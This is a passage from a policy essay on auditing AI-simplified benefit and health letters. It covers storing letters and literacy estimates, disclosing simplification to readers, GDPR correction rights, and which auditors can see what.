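The woman who is losing her housing benefit might miss her deadline and argue on appeal that her letter never gave it. Her neighbor's letter, about a similar decision, did. To find out why, the appeal body needs four things from the office for each claimant:

- the version it sent
- the estimate of literacy behind that version
- the data that produced the estimate
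- the standard version for the same case

The letters alone would show only that the neighbor was told more. To compare them properly, an auditor would also need the estimates and data, which could show whether the office's system had judged the woman a poor reader, and the standard versions, which would show whether the deadline was dropped during adaptation or was never there.

The office should keep a copy of each letter, along with the prompt, the date and the model version. It can't reliably recreate a missing letter, because the model may have changed and may write something different each time. For price audits, Huang and Hooker recommend storing the complete data with a digital fingerprint that would reveal later changes.

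To protect the claimant's privacy, the office can store the literacy estimate apart from her main file, allow access only for appeals and audits, and delete it once the deadline for appeals has passed. If the office sends everyone the same plain letter, it doesn't need to estimate literacy or store the result.

### Whether to tell readers and let them correct the estimate

People who favor disclosure can argue that readers can't correct a judgment of their literacy if they don't know about it. If told, a skilled reader whom the system had misjudged could quickly correct the mistake. Opponents can reply that a notice saying "We simplified this letter because you may have trouble reading" would humiliate people who have hidden the problem even from their families. The notice would also make the letter longer.

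No study seems to have tested how people react to such a notice. The closest evidence comes from a hiring experiment, *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?* (2026). An appeal or an opt-out affected job seekers' preferences about as much when the AI's error rate was 10% as when it was 30%. This suggests that people may want a way to object even to a system that is usually right. The result for explanations was similar, but it met only the planned margin of 0.05 and just missed a stricter one of 0.03.

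Under the GDPR, people can ask for the personal data an organization holds about them and have mistakes corrected. A literacy estimate would probably count as personal data, but an error in an estimate is harder to prove than an error in an address.

A notice that describes the letter instead of the reader settles most of the dispute. It could read, "This is the short version. Call this number for the full one, or to choose which you get in future." The reader then knows that another version exists and can overrule the estimate of their literacy without seeing a score. Anyone who asks should still be able to see the estimate, and the short version must contain every core fact.

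### Who can carry out the audit

| Auditor | What it can see | What it usually can't see |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | The model, its training and its test results | Case files, letters as sent, what recipients did |
| Hospital or benefits office | Case files, prompts, estimates, letters, appeals or readmissions | How the developer trained the model |
| Regulator | Whatever the law lets it demand from the others | Anything they did not record |
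| Outside researchers | Public models and letters that recipients share | The office's prompts and estimates, and the versions other people got |

The hospital or benefits office has access to the most evidence, but it has a reason not to audit its explanations, since doing so might lead to more appeals or lawsuits. Developers can test a model on thousands of invented cases before release, which would reveal its general tendencies but not the effects of a bad prompt written by one office.

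Outside researchers are more independent but may test the wrong system. Pu, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges of Auditing*, put the same 50 health questions to OpenAI's models through ChatGPT and through the programming interface that researchers normally use. ChatGPT's answers were easier to read with GPT-5.3 (grade 8.0, against 8.9 through the programming interface) but harder with GPT-5.4 (11.8 against 10.9). The medical content differed less, but a researcher who used only the programming interface would have misjudged the reading level of the answers ordinary users got.

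Pu and colleagues also tried ChatGPT Health, a part of ChatGPT for personal health questions. It did not activate for eight of the 50 questions, and all eight were about someone else's health. A daughter who asks about her father's discharge letter might therefore get a different service from the one researchers tested.

Pu and colleagues want regulators to make developers give researchers access to the systems consumers actually use. A regulator could apply the same idea to a benefits office by having it run pairs of invented claimants, differing only in signs of literacy, through its live system. If the office allows only a limited number of test cases, the regulator can check the results against its margin as they arrive. *Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access* (2026) develops this approach for auditors with restricted access. Because the claimants are invented, the regulator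 can read every version of the explanation without exposing anyone's private data.
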